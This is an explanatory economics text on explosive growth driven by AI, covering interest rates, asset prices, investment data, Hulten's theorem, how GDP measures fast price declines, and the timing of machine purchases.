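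Hanson extrapolated the rising fraction of capital invested since 1750 and estimated that the transition to the fast mode would come around 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a comment published with the essay, objected that this trend rested on three data points plus a very crude fourth. Bostrom also suggested that people might save more than in 1750 because a monarch or a plague is less likely to deprive them of the proceeds. Hanson conceded that the extrapolation was problematic. The trend also contains little information beyond the fact that growth had sped up, because Hanson inferred the fraction invested from growth rates with the same model instead of measuring it.

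The division into supply and demand is more useful than the date because it shows what Nordhaus left out by fixing the savings rate and can be used to check his claims about interest rates.

### Does the return on capital fall to zero?

Nordhaus's 2015 working paper states that as growth accelerates, the return on capital and real interest rates fall to zero. It also states that the return on capital (r) will not exceed the growth rate (g). The January 2017 revision repeats the first statement. Both statements appear to conflict with his equations.

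In the explosive case output approaches cAK, so one more machine adds cA, which rises without limit because technology A improves at the rate h. After wear, the return and the growth rate are

r = cA − δ

g = h − δ + s × cA

and so r − g = (1 − s) × cA − h. The savings rate s is below 1 and cA keeps rising, so r eventually exceeds g by an ever larger margin. In the earlier numerical example, h was 10 percent, growth began at 30 percent and machines didn't wear out. If people save a fifth of output, that example gives:

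| Years from the start | Return on capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 7 | 201% | 50% |
| 14 | 406% | 91% |
| 21 | 817% | 173% |

Technical progress may make new machines cheaper instead of improving old ones, so that owners of old machines lose 10 percent of their value a year. That would lower every return in the table by 10 percentage points without changing the pattern.

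The return on capital can fall for a while before labour stops mattering, but the fall ends as capital's share of income rises. With σ at 1.25 and capital earning 20 percent of income, the return falls whenever effective capital per worker grows faster than about 16 percent a year.

Nordhaus refers in this passage to Keynes's "euthanasia of the rentier", in which people accumulate capital until one more unit earns almost nothing. Nordhaus himself points out that this scenario belongs to the case where σ is below 1, so the statement about returns fits that case and not the explosion. The slip may also come from the return per *effective* unit of capital, which does fall, though toward c and not toward zero. But owners hold actual machines, each of which contains more effective units every year. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of monthly indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy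 Lab, rests on the same reasoning as the table, that under explosive growth each unit of capital produces more and interest rates rise.

The economist Thomas Piketty made the comparison of r with g famous by using it to explain why fortunes outgrow the economy. As Trammell recounts, Piketty found that rich people's capital tends to grow faster partly because they save more, but mainly because large fortunes earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. In the first year of the table, output grows by 30 percent. An owner who reinvests everything doubles her stock of machines that year, while one who saves a fifth, like everybody else, adds only 20 percent. A return above the growth rate therefore concentrates wealth only if some owners save more or earn more than others.

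A fixed savings rate becomes hard to believe at such returns. If the return stayed at 100 percent a year, a household that lived on capital income and followed the saving rule with θ = 1 would save 99 percent of that income, and its consumption would grow by 99 percent a year. With θ = 2, it would save about half. Technology sets the return in this economy, and households' willingness to postpone consumption determines how fast the economy grows at that return.

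The interest rate also depends on the good in which it is measured. In Trammell and Korinek's example of machines that build machines, the stock of machines grows by 60 percent a year and consumption by 20 percent, while machines get about 40 percent a year cheaper relative to consumer goods. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, a person who lends consumer goods earns 21 percent. A person who lends machines and is repaid in machines earns about 61 percent, but each machine then buys fewer consumer goods. The interest rate measured in consumer goods can therefore be modest even when the machine sector is very productive.

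### What long-term rates reveal

If traders expected explosive growth within a few decades, long-term interest rates should already be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to infer forecasts of advanced AI from financial markets. They argue that the prediction holds whether the AI turns out well or badly, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or may not live to spend the money. An extinction risk of 1 percent a year adds about 1 percentage point to the rate, just as more impatience would.

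The argument applies to assets that have nothing to do with computers, because it is based on a change in the value of having money later. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) gives US Treasury bonds as an example.

In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over that horizon or markets were badly underestimating it.

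Long-term interest rates matter because an accelerating economy looks ordinary for a long time. On the earlier path that starts at 3 percent growth and reaches infinity after 33 years, with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, today's one-year rate would be about 4 percent. The ten-year rate would be 4.6 percent, the 20-year rate 5.6 percent and the 30-year rate 8.7 percent. A trader would struggle to distinguish that ten-year rate from the rate in an economy growing steadily at 3.5 percent.

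Uncertainty makes even the 30-year rate less informative than the saving rule suggests. Suppose growth will either stay at 2 percent or jump to 30 percent ten years from now, and consider a bond that pays $100 in 30 years.

| Probability of the jump | Price of the bond | 30-year interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $33 | 3.8% |
| 50% | $21 | 5.4% |
| 80% | $8.50 | 8.6% |
| 100% | $0.34 | 20.9% |

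A 20 percent chance of a jump to explosive growth raises the bond's interest rate by less than a percentage point. If the jump happens, people will be more than 200 times as rich as today when the bond pays, and $100 will mean almost nothing to them. Investors therefore value the bond almost entirely for what it pays if growth stays slow, so its price is roughly proportional to the probability of slow growth. Averaging the slow-growth and explosive-growth interest rates, weighted by their probabilities, would give 6.6 percent, which is far too high.

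By the same calculation, a 20 percent chance of extinction before the bond matures would also lower its price to $33. A rise in the rate to 3.8 percent therefore wouldn't show whether traders thought explosive growth or extinction had become more likely. Low long-term rates are good evidence that traders don't consider explosive growth likely, but poor evidence of whether they put its probability at 2 percent or 15 percent.

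### Why rates could stay low anyway

The saving rule applies to each person's own consumption. If the gains go to a few people, the average growth rate can differ greatly from what most savers expect for themselves. A translator who expects machines to cut her income by 5 percent a year would, with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, accept an interest rate of minus 4 percent. A chip-factory owner who expects his consumption to grow by 30 percent a year would pay up to 31 percent to borrow. If they can trade freely, she lends to him until the two rates meet somewhere in between. But lenders rarely accept expected future wealth as collateral. If the owner can't borrow much, savers like the translator keep the rate low throughout the boom.

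Inequality can also push rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect their wealth to determine how much AI labour they will control once it arrives. Capital then provides a claim on future AI labour as well as rental income, so households hold it even when the rental income is low. Lenders give up that claim and require more interest to compensate. In the baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent, against about 3 percent without competition for AI labour. The interest rate then differs from the rental return on capital, which it equals in simpler models, so it is a misleading measure of how productive capital is.

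Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a blog post replying to Chow and colleagues, raises a different objection, that economic growth is "not really one thing". People can get more of what they already buy, or they can get things that no money could buy before, and the two affect saving differently. If incomes rose 14-fold in ten years, or 30 percent a year, and people could buy only today's goods, an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them as now. If that decade also brought an expensive treatment that added 20 healthy years to a life, an extra dollar might still be worth half as much as now. The interest rate needed to keep them willing to save would then be about 8 percent, not 31. Measured growth is the same in both cases, so using a single θ estimated from past behaviour could give a badly wrong interest rate.

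Traders who foresee the jump may still leave much of the pricing error in place. A trader who is certain of the jump knows that the $41 bond is worth 34 cents. She can borrow the bond, sell it, and buy it back when the price falls. If other traders come to share her view in five years, she makes almost $41 while her income is still ordinary. If they change their minds only when growth arrives, she profits when she is already rich and has little use for the money. In the meantime, she has to post collateral whenever the bond's price rises. For most mispriced assets, a few informed traders have a strong incentive to move the price. Here that incentive is weaker because the profit is worth least to them if it arrives with the growth they are betting on.

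These objections mainly concern what people can infer from interest rates before growth accelerates. They don't make it plausible that rates would stay at 3 percent while everybody's consumption visibly grew by 30 percent a year.

### When profits and discount rates both jump

A bond pays a fixed sum, so a higher interest rate can only lower its price. Shares entitle their owners to payouts that may grow with the economy. If payouts grow at a steady rate, a share is worth this year's payout divided by the interest rate minus that growth rate. If they grow as fast as consumption, the saving rule turns this into

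price = payout / (ρ + (θ − 1) × g)

Growth raises future payouts and also makes people value them less, and θ decides which effect is larger. With ρ at 1 percent:

| θ | Price as a multiple of this year's payout, at 2% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 167 | No finite price |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 33 | 3 |

Actual multiples are lower than most of these, largely because investors want extra return for taking risk. The important comparison is across each row. With θ at 2, share prices would fall by about 90 percent on the day investors learned that growth had permanently shifted to 30 percent, even though every company was about to earn far more.

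When θ is exactly 1, growth drops out of the formula, and the total value of shares depends only on the fraction of total consumption that shareholders' payouts will buy. If automation eventually triples this fraction, share prices can at most triple, however fast the economy grows. People who expect AI to multiply the stock market a hundredfold are implicitly assuming either a low θ or a very long wait before they sell.

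Individual companies can do much better or worse. If θ is 1 and the economy grows by 30 percent a year, the interest rate is 31 percent. The share price of a railway whose payouts continue to grow by 2 percent a year then falls from 100 times its payout to about 3 times. The share price of an AI company whose payouts grow by 40 percent a year for a decade and then keep pace with the economy rises to about 260 times its payout. The biggest winners may also be companies that don't exist yet, in which case an index of today's shares could fall even if forecasts of enormous AI profits came true.

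### Reading growth from investment

Companies' spending is another indication of what they expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the paper puts it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of American GDP, whereas telecommunications investment peaked at 1.5 percent in the late 1990s.

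Wachter and Wachter then ask how productive AI must become for this spending to break even. In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants rises in proportion to its productivity, so they can use the size of an investment surge to infer the productivity jump that managers expect. They find a 2.7-fold increase in the AI sector's productivity. They take industry forecasts to suggest that firms also see a chance of further jumps, so they add a two-year window with a 50 percent chance each year of another jump of the same size.

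The resulting scenarios add 5 to 58 percentage points to American GDP by 2030, though the paper's introduction gives a figure nearer 40 for the top case, which it calls the singularity. AI makes up 8 to 39 percent of the economy in these scenarios. Even 58 points in four years is much slower than explosive growth, since growth of 30 percent a year would add 186 points over the same period.

The inference depends on managers being right, or at least not all being wrong in the same direction. Hanson's race is a reason to doubt it, because a firm that fears losing a market to a rival may build data centres early and accept a poor return. Heavy spending would then reflect the prize for being first more than total output. However, Wachter and Wachter also assume that global investors supply capital at a fixed required return, which then cancels out of the calculation. If expected growth raised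 that return, as the saving rule implies, firms would need an even larger jump in productivity to justify the same spending.

Wachter and Wachter's results for interest rates show how much uncertainty matters. Expected long-term growth is about 7 percent a year. If that growth were certain, and with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, the saving rule would give an interest rate of 8 percent, 5 percentage points more than at 2 percent growth. They find that the rate on safe assets rises by only about half a point, while the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand on shares, rises by about 3 points. As with the 30-year bond, people want safe assets for the futures in which the boom doesn't arrive. Shares do well when everybody is already rich, so investors hold them only if they offer a higher average return.

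### Shares as insurance

That last step assumes that a boom is good for the people who own the shares. Chen (2026), whose work Wachter and Wachter discuss, treats the singularity as a disaster for people in the economy. In that case, AI shares could serve as insurance against it.

A share that pays $100 if machines take over most work next year, and nothing otherwise, pays $10 on average if the chance of that happening is 10 percent. If θ is 1 and we ignore one year of impatience, a household that would become ten times as rich in that event values each dollar it would receive then at 10 cents today, so it would pay $1 for the share. A household that would lose half its consumption values each of those dollars at $2, so it would pay $20.

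The two households agree about the technology and its probability. An observer therefore can't infer much about expected profits from the share's price without also knowing who is buying and what they fear. High prices for AI companies could mean that investors expect a boom, or that workers with savings are insuring their wages. This insurance is incomplete, because the people who most need it often have no savings to buy shares, and the claim pays only if courts and governments still honour it. Bostrom made this last point about Hanson's model in 1998, noting that property rights might be unenforceable after a singularity.

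### Present values near a finite-time singularity

On a path where output becomes infinite at a definite date, the interest rate must also become infinite, because it rises with growth. A bond that matures on that date is worth nothing today. On the path with 33 years to go, output two days before the end is 6,000 times today's level. A bond that pays $100 at that point is worth about one cent today if ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1.

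It is less obvious what happens to the value of everything people will consume along the way, because the quantity goes to infinity while the value of each unit goes to zero. Let y be consumption relative to today. Ignoring impatience, one unit at a later date is worth y^(−θ) units now, and there are y of them, so the total for that date is

y × y^(−θ) = y^(1 − θ)

If θ is 1, a year of consumption is worth the same at every date, however rich people are. If θ is above 1, its value falls toward zero as the singularity approaches, and if θ is below 1, it rises without limit. These cases parallel those for computing, whose share of spending can stay constant, fall or rise, respectively, as it becomes almost free.

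The sum over all dates may be finite even if the value at each date rises without limit, because the period of very fast growth is so brief. When the growth rate is proportional to y^b, the sum is finite if θ is greater than 1 − b. The next table gives this sum in years of today's consumption, again without impatience and with growth starting at 3 percent.

| θ | Value of a year's consumption when people are 1,000 times as rich | All consumption up to the singularity, b = 1 (33 years away) | All consumption up to the singularity, b = 0.5 (67 years away) |
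|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 years of today's | 67 years of today's | Infinite |
| 1 | 1 year of today's | 33 years of today's | 67 years of today's |
| 2 | 9 hours of today's | 17 years of today's | 22 years of today's |

When θ is at least 1, someone planning for the future hardly needs to know whether output becomes infinite, because the last year before the singularity contributes at most as much as this year does, and the bond market can price everything up to that point.

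When the sum is infinite, no saving plan is best, because a sacrifice of any size today would be worthwhile if it raised consumption near the end by even a tiny fixed fraction. A physical limit on output would make the sum finite, but its size would depend on that limit. With θ and b both at 0.5, consumption up to the point where people are 1,000 times as rich is worth 230 years of today's consumption. If output can rise to a million times today's level before the limit takes hold, consumption up to that point is worth 460 years.

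## Valuing very large changes with marginal prices

Economists use prices to add up very different goods when they calculate that output rises a thousandfold in a growth model. A price gives the value of one more unit, so it is a good guide to the value of small changes. Multiplying it by a huge change in quantity can greatly overstate or understate the value of that change.

### One more hour of light

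A household values the first hour of lamplight each night at $8, and each further hour at half as much as the one before. At $4 an hour it buys two hours, which are worth $12 to it and cost $8. The $4 difference is its consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers would pay for something minus what they do pay.

Better lamps then cut the price a thousandfold, to 0.4 cents an hour, and the household buys eleven hours for about 4 cents. The nine extra hours would be worth $36 at the old price and less than 4 cents at the new one, but the household itself values them at $3.99 in total. It also saves almost $8 on its bill, so its surplus rises by about $12 a night.

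Each price correctly measured the value of one more hour at the time. But that value fell a thousandfold between the two, so no single price can represent all the values in between. Adding up the marginal values hour by hour gives the correct total. The household now spends 4 cents a night on something it would pay almost $16 to keep.

### Hulten's theorem

The same problem comes up when economists ask how much a better technology in one industry adds to the whole economy. For small improvements, a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 gives a simple answer:

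rise in total output ≈ (industry's sales / GDP) × rise in its productivity

If mills sell flour worth 4 percent of GDP and become 1 percent more productive, total output rises by 0.04 percent. The mills can now make the same flour with 1 percent fewer inputs. Under competition, those inputs cost 1 percent of the mills' sales and can add the same amount to output elsewhere, because every input is paid its marginal product in every use. An economist can therefore calculate the gain without knowing who buys the flour or where the freed inputs go.

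The formula uses sales, including sales to other firms, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. In a town that produces $100 of bread from $40 of flour and some labour, bakers have a share of 100 percent and millers 40 percent. If both become 1 percent more productive, the town gets 1.4 percent more bread, because the bakers receive more flour and also use it better.

The theorem assumes an efficient economy. If a monopolist sets the price of flour, or the mills pollute a river, sales are the wrong weight even for a tiny change.

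### When the sales share misleads

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and American electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two should do equal damage. Few people would expect this if the shocks were large, because shoppers can go to another store but a factory without power stops.

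A simple formula shows how far apart the two cases can be. Let A be a sector's output relative to its starting level and λ its initial share of sales. If the output of everything else stays the same, total output relative to its starting level is

Y = [λ × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − λ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

In the next table, λ is 4 percent. The elasticities are illustrative, with 0.3 for something like electricity and 3 for something like a single chain of stores.

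| Change in the sector's output | Total output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% | −0.04% | −0.04% | −0.04% |
| Falls by 90% | −62% | −9% | −5% |
| Rises tenfold | +2% | +10% | +23% |

A sector's sales share is enough to value a 1 percent change in its output, but the value of a 90 percent loss depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 1, the sector's share never changes, and Hulten's rule holds for changes of any size as long as one compounds the growth rates. When σ is below 1, the rule understates the harm from losing a good and overstates the benefit of having more of it.

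Baqaee and Farhi's correction accounts for the change in the sector's share. To a second-order approximation, the right weight is the average of the share before and after the shock. When they apply this to the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss rises from 0.23 percent of world output, using the initial share, to 0.61 percent. The ratio of these figures implies that oil's share of world output roughly quadrupled as oil became scarce.

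They also note that the outputs of different industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. Losing one AI company might therefore do less damage than its sales suggest, because customers could switch to another, but losing all AI services after other producers had come to depend on them could do far more. When an industry improves, its sales tend to overstate the benefit. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the shift of spending towards sectors with slower productivity growth reduced the total growth of American productivity between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

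### A 2024 forecast built on the rule

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem to forecast AI's effect on productivity. *Productivity growth*, an online explainer, gives his inputs in round numbers. About a fifth of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and firms can profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, or 5 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent, productivity would rise by 5 percent of 14 percent, or 0.7 percent, over ten years. Goldman Sachs projected about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade, roughly twenty times as much in total.

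At this scale, Hulten's approximation is accurate enough. If σ between tasks is 0.5, allowing for the change in shares lowers the estimate by about 0.03 percentage points. But if AI made the same 5 percent of tasks a thousand times cheaper, Hulten's rule would give a gain of 41 percent, while the exact calculation would give only 10 percent.

The inputs are easier to criticise. Acemoglu took the cost saving from early experiments with chatbots, and his calculation leaves out new products and faster research. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030, AI does about as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed, but in their extreme scenario it does about six times as many.

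So far, the aggregate data do not show a large effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has added little to American productivity growth and attribute the recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Their judgment is consistent with Acemoglu's low estimate, but also with a slow start to a much larger effect, since they find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

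### Growth is a weighted sum

Real (inflation-adjusted) GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by their shares of spending, as in Nordhaus's example of information and handicrafts. But these weights depend on prices, which change as the economy grows.

The earlier household with $100 to spend shows how much this can matter. It first split its spending equally between computing and care. With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing let it buy 61 times as much computing and 1.9 times as much care. How much did its overall consumption grow?

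- At the old prices, both goods count equally, and the average of 61 and 1.9 is about 32. Consumption rose 32-fold.
- At the new prices, the original basket would cost $50.05, and the household spends $100. Consumption doubled.
- By the exact cost-of-living calculation, the household is as well off as if it had 3.8 times its old income at the old prices. Consumption rose 3.8-fold.

Old prices overstate the gain from new computing because they value even the last unit as highly as the household valued computing when it was scarce, while new prices understate the gain by treating all computing as if it had always been almost worthless. *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, a 2021 essay by John Wentworth, uses the second bias to argue that GDP can grow smoothly even during dramatic technical change. At recent prices, goods that have become very cheap get almost no weight, so measured growth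 mostly follows the goods that no invention transformed.

Most statistical agencies no longer use one set of prices for a whole period. They calculate growth over each short interval with the prices of that interval, then multiply the results together. This is a chained index. The American version is a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of growth at the interval's old prices and growth at its new prices. Here is the same household if the thousandfold fall takes ten years, at a constant rate:

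| | At first-year prices | Chained Fisher index | At final-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 41% | 37% | 17% |
| Growth in year 5 | 41% | 13% | 6% |
| Growth in year 10 | 41% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| All ten years | 32-fold | 3.8-fold | 2-fold |

By Davidson's threshold of 30 percent, this household's consumption grows explosively throughout the decade at first-year prices, only in the first year according to the chained index, and never at final-year prices. The chained total is almost exactly right because the index adds up small changes at prices close to those people faced, just as one can add up the value of light hour by hour.

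Statisticians can use prices to measure a very large change if it arrives in small steps and they record prices at each one. But prices must change only a little in each step, and under explosive growth they may change too much in a year. If the entire thousandfold fall happened between two annual surveys, the Fisher index would show a 7.9-fold rise, more than twice the true figure. Statisticians would then need monthly or even weekly prices to be as accurate as they are now with annual prices.

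### Twenty-seven-fold growth that hardly shows

AI services already have price changes this large. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates "AI GDP" by treating all American data centres and AI laboratories as an island economy that imports electricity and labour. AI GDP is the value of the island's output, including newly trained models, minus its imports. In current dollars, it grew about 145 percent, from $102 billion in 2024 to $251 billion in 2025.

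To measure real growth, they track the lowest price of AI output at fixed levels of performance. The price per token (a fragment of a word) falls by about 97 percent a year. Because answers are getting longer, the price of a comparable amount of work falls more slowly, by about 94 percent a year. With this adjustment, real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in 2024 and slightly more in 2025.

In 2023 dollars, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about the size of the whole American economy, but no one would have paid that much for it. The figure is like valuing eleven hours of lamplight at $4 an hour, because both apply a price to far more than people would buy at that price.

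Even so, very little of this growth appears in headline GDP. Most AI output is used in other firms' production, so statisticians subtract it to avoid counting it twice, and AI revenue is small compared with the rest of the economy. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvement had passed directly into final goods, it would have added 2 percentage points to American growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, which they regard as an upper bound. Their quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and a sixteenfold fall in the price of a given score needn't make AI sixteen times as useful to a law firm.

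Korinek and McKelvey concede that earlier worries of this kind came to little. Studies of computers and the internet found that official statistics did miss some growth, but too little to explain why productivity had slowed. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different. Faster chips and free websites still needed people's time to produce anything of value, which limited how much growth the statistics could miss. If AI replaces human work, that limit weakens. Buyers would then compare AI with a worker's wage, and the price of AI might fall more slowly while its share of spending rose.

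### What the statistics miss

An error in measuring technology does not always cause an error in measuring total growth. Suppose statisticians fail to notice that airlines' booking software has improved. They will underestimate what the software industry produced and overestimate how much more productive airlines became, but they will still count the extra flights that the software made possible. Nordhaus found that American businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002, so most mistakes about its quality would cancel in this way.

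The other 23 percent went to consumers, and there the mistakes don't cancel. Nordhaus puts these purchases at about 2.5 percent of GDP and supposes that statisticians understate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper bound. He concludes that this would lower measured growth by 0.025 points a year, but 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points. By his figures, American productivity grew 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. An understatement of 0.25 points is a quarter of that, but still far too small to hide explosive growth.

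Entirely new goods pose a different problem because they have no earlier price for comparison. In principle, a statistical agency can take the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good and treat its arrival as a fall from that price. In practice, agencies usually wait until the good is on sale and record only later price changes. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that ignoring the arrival of mobile phones overstated official telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year. Their own index also leaves out the effect of new arrivals, because each new top tier of AI performance enters only in the month after it appears.

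The gap widens when goods get cheap quickly. If lamplight had first gone on sale at 0.4 cents an hour, the household would have gained almost $16 a night, but the statistics would have recorded 4 cents of spending.

Free services are the extreme case. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* predicts that AI will bring people large benefits at almost no charge, and cites the economist Martin Feldstein's observation that telecommunications' share of GDP hardly changed through decades of extraordinary improvement. The article also describes the reverse case, in which every firm uses AI to write more persuasive advertisements, and the amount of marketing rises but consumers are no better off. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data.

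One response is to measure the benefits directly. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025) presents a measure of welfare that includes new and free goods, based on asking people how much they would have to be paid to go without something, such as a social network, for a month. This method can measure value where the market price is zero, but the result depends on which goods the researchers ask about. If they add the benefits of Facebook but don't subtract the lost benefits of the evening activities it replaced, they will overstate growth.

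A more basic problem with counting total surplus is that it has no natural zero point. The surplus from electric light depends on whether the alternative is candles or darkness. For water, the alternative is death, and most people would give up everything they own to avoid it. The same is true of food and air, so adding up the surplus from each would count the same income several times. A *change* in surplus between two actual situations doesn't have this problem. Calculating the gain from the cheaper lamps, about $12 a night, didn't require imagining a world without light. Statisticians can therefore ask how much people have gained from free AI services since last year, even if there is no sensible answer to how much all technology is worth.

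### Machines, energy and GDP

Some forecasts of an explosion are about technology and industry rather than GDP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and then bring explosive industrial expansion. Its examples from the past century include antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the moon landing. One can count discoveries, factories or kilowatts without knowing what anyone would pay for them.

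Physical growth and measured GDP growth can differ even in a simple model. In Trammell and Korinek's example of machines that build machines, the stock of machines grows by 60 percent a year and consumption by 20 percent. If new machines account for a quarter of all spending, chained GDP grows by about 30 percent (a quarter of 60 plus three quarters of 20). All three growth rates are correct, but they measure different things.

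The best measure depends on what one wants to know. Energy use shows how close an economy is to using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the number of drones a country can build in a month may matter more to its neighbours than its GDP, but neither shows how much better people live. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) objects that most economic studies of AI estimate how much it will raise productivity, and few address what the extra productivity will be for. Weighting goods by price partly answers that question, because a good gets a large weight only if somebody is still willing to pay for more of it.

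Marginal prices also make uneven progress look slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development. If the fast-growing products can't easily replace the slow-growing ones, the Baumol effect will keep GDP growth lower than one would expect from a list of inventions. Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will reach double digits soon, add that GDP may also leave out some of AI's benefits.

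### What "explosive growth" can mean

When output is weighted by prices, it grows by 30 percent a year only if the goods that people still pay for become more plentiful at that average rate. If half of spending goes to things that don't grow, the rest must grow by 60 percent. If 90 percent of spending does, the rest must grow by 300 percent and keep its 10 percent share while doing so. The claim that price-weighted output will grow explosively is therefore much stronger than the claim that computing, robots or scientific papers will.

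A chained index can establish whether that is happening from one month to the next, but it is less reliable for comparing people's lives before and after, particularly if the most important goods are new. If a decade brought a cure for ageing, someone living before it might find that no amount of money, spent on the goods of that time, would make her as well off as people afterwards. Someone living after it might be willing to give up to 90 percent of her income to avoid going back. People have become infinitely richer by the first person's comparison, but ten times as rich by the second's.

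## Investing when prices change quickly

Statisticians can keep up with fast price changes by recording prices more often. But a firm that buys a machine pays today's price for equipment that will work for years, so it has to guess how fast the price will fall.

### What a machine costs per year

A firm buys a machine for $100,000 and could sell it after a year. By then it has paid 5 percent interest on the money, and wear has taken 5 percent off the machine's value. The price of new machines has also fallen by 40 percent, which drags down the price of used ones. Economists call the sum of these costs the user cost:

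yearly cost = price × (interest + wear + expected price fall)

Here the cost is 50 percent of the price, so the machine must earn $50,000 in its first year to be worth owning. (Adding the percentages slightly overstates the cost, because the part that wears out would have lost some of its value anyway. The exact figure is $48,000.) If new machines kept their price, $10,000 would be enough. If their price fell as before but interest were 31 percent, the rate that went with 30 percent growth in the earlier bond example, the machine would have to earn about three quarters of its price.

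A 40 percent fall is realistic for AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, estimate that the price of leading AI models, adjusted for capability, fell by 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. They had only 19 model releases to work with, and their 95 percent confidence interval runs from 14 to 56 percent. (The main user-cost formula in their preliminary draft subtracts the price fall, but the derivation in a footnote adds it, which is correct.)

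Next year's buyers will pay $60,000 for the same machine and need only $30,000 a year to break even. Competition from them lowers what the older machine can earn, so its owner has to recover most of the cost early. The next table treats all rates as continuously compounded.

| Interest, wear and price fall | Yearly cost as a share of price | Share of the cost recovered in the first six months | In the first two years |
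|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 0% | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 5%, 5%, 40% | 50% | 22% | 63% |
| 31%, 5%, 40% | 76% | 32% | 78% |

Delays therefore become very expensive. If a machine stands idle for its first six months because the building has no power, its owner loses about 5 percent of its value in the first case and almost a third in the last.

A firm can also lose money by buying too early, even when the machine would pay for itself several times over. Suppose the $100,000 machine saves the firm $30,000 a year at first, and the savings shrink by 5 percent a year as the machine wears out. At 5 percent interest, those savings are worth about $300,000 today. But waiting a year forgoes only $30,000 in savings and avoids $48,000 in user cost, so the firm should wait. After a year, the user cost has fallen to slightly less than $30,000, and the firm should buy. At 31 percent interest, it should wait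 almost a year longer.

### Finishing sooner by starting later

Waiting can even get a job done earlier. Take a computation that needs five years on today's machines, and let the speed of new machines double every year. A firm that waits w years, buys one machine and keeps it until the job is done will finish after

w + 5/2^w years

| Start after | Computing time | Finish after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
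| 1 year | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 years | 0.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 5 years | 0.2 years | 5.2 years |

It is best to start after about 1.8 years. Machines get faster at a continuous rate of 69 percent a year, so each day of waiting takes 0.69 days off a job that would last one year, and 3.5 days off a job that would last five. For a job of any size, waiting stops being worthwhile once the newest machine could finish it in 1/0.69, or about 1.44, years.

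*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath et al., 1999) calculates this threshold for computers whose speed doubles every 18 months. The threshold is 26 months, and *Computational Asteroseismology* repeats the paper's rule that nobody should begin a longer computation on existing machines. *Simulations* (2012) gives the same formula but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If progress stopped soon after the firm decided to wait, the firm would gain nothing from the delay.

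The case for waiting also depends on the firm having to use one machine for the whole job. If it could move the unfinished job to the newest machine at any moment, it would start immediately and finish after 2.2 years. Renting computing by the hour lets the firm do this without taking on the risk of changes in machine prices. The firm still pays the user cost through the rent, because the owner has to charge for the machine's loss of value.

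### Why rivals buy early

Competition can make it profitable to buy before the user cost has fallen far enough. Two firms are considering the same machine, and for each of them buying now costs $20,000 more than waiting a year. The first firm to open wins customers worth $50,000, and if both open at once they share those customers equally. One firm's profit is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival buys now |
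|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $25,000 | $0 |
| Firm buys now | $30,000 | $5,000 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm earns $5,000 more by buying now than by waiting. Both therefore buy now and earn $5,000 each, although they would have earned $25,000 each if both had waited. This is a small version of Hanson's race between investors. The $40,000 the two firms give up isn't necessarily a loss to society, because customers may gain from getting the service a year sooner, but the firms don't count that gain when they decide.

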